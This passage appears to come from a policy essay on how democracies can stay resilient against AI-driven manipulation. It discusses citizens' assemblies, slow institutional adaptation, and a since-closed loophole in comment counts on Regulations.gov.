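Assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members. A random group of 100 from a region where 40% favor closing the hospital will normally include 30 to 50 who do. That is accurate enough to show the council that opinion is divided, but not to settle a close vote. Often only a few percent of those invited accept, and they may be more interested in politics than their neighbors, which matching by age and region can't correct.

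Ireland has used assemblies more than most countries. Its assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters approved the necessary constitutional change in 2018. A later assembly recommended changes to the constitution's provisions on families and care. The government put its own wording to a referendum in March 2024, and voters rejected both proposals by more than two to one. Voters in Ontario also rejected an assembly's recommendation. Assemblies protect their own discussions better than the decisions that follow, because swarms could flood the referendum campaign or spread the claim that the organizers had rigged the selection of members.

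### Resilience, and who adapts faster

None of these defenses would stop every swarm or every flood of requests, so a democracy also needs to keep working when some get through. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for this kind of resilience to AI risks in general. They favor many kinds of defense but call resilience the most neglected one, which "must become central". They expect the speed of societal change to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI's capabilities improve. They see institutions as a source of stability in the meantime, but think they need serious reform.

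This is a reason for optimism about step 3 of the five-step argument. Courts and agencies change slowly, and their habits and rules may stay in place while people adapt to AI agents.

But the same slowness can be a weakness. A ministry has to buy software, train staff and change its rules before it can use AI well, while a swarm's operator needs only a few people and a credit card. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) see AI adoption outpacing safeguards in American critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Those organizations at least choose when to adopt AI, whereas a benefits court has no say over when its applicants start using it.

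If the federal comment bill became law today, the government would have 240 days to issue guidance, and agencies would have a year to set their policies and 18 months to update their websites. If caseloads at some German benefits courts kept rising as fast as they did in 2025, they would nearly double in those 18 months.

Some institutions have moved much faster. Until September 2026, anyone commenting on Regulations.gov, the US government's comment site, could attach a file, state that it represented up to 999,999 people and have that number added to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received about 164,000. Marcum and Haddad published their test in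 July, and on September 4 the agency that runs the site removed the question about how many people a file represented. They don't know whether their article prompted the change.

The agency could make that repair by itself. The Irish office that limited the length of appeals could also act alone, and it did so before the flood arrived. Changes that need a new law, a bigger budget or cooperation between several agencies take years. So institutions will probably adapt quickly where one official can change a form, but too slowly where they need more judges or a national identity system. Giving officials more freedom to make small changes would help, but it would also make it easier for them to shut people out.

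Much of a society's resilience requires no new technology. If the council sends someone to 400 randomly chosen homes and most people answer, it will know what residents think about the hospital to within about 5 percentage points, however many personas are on the forum.
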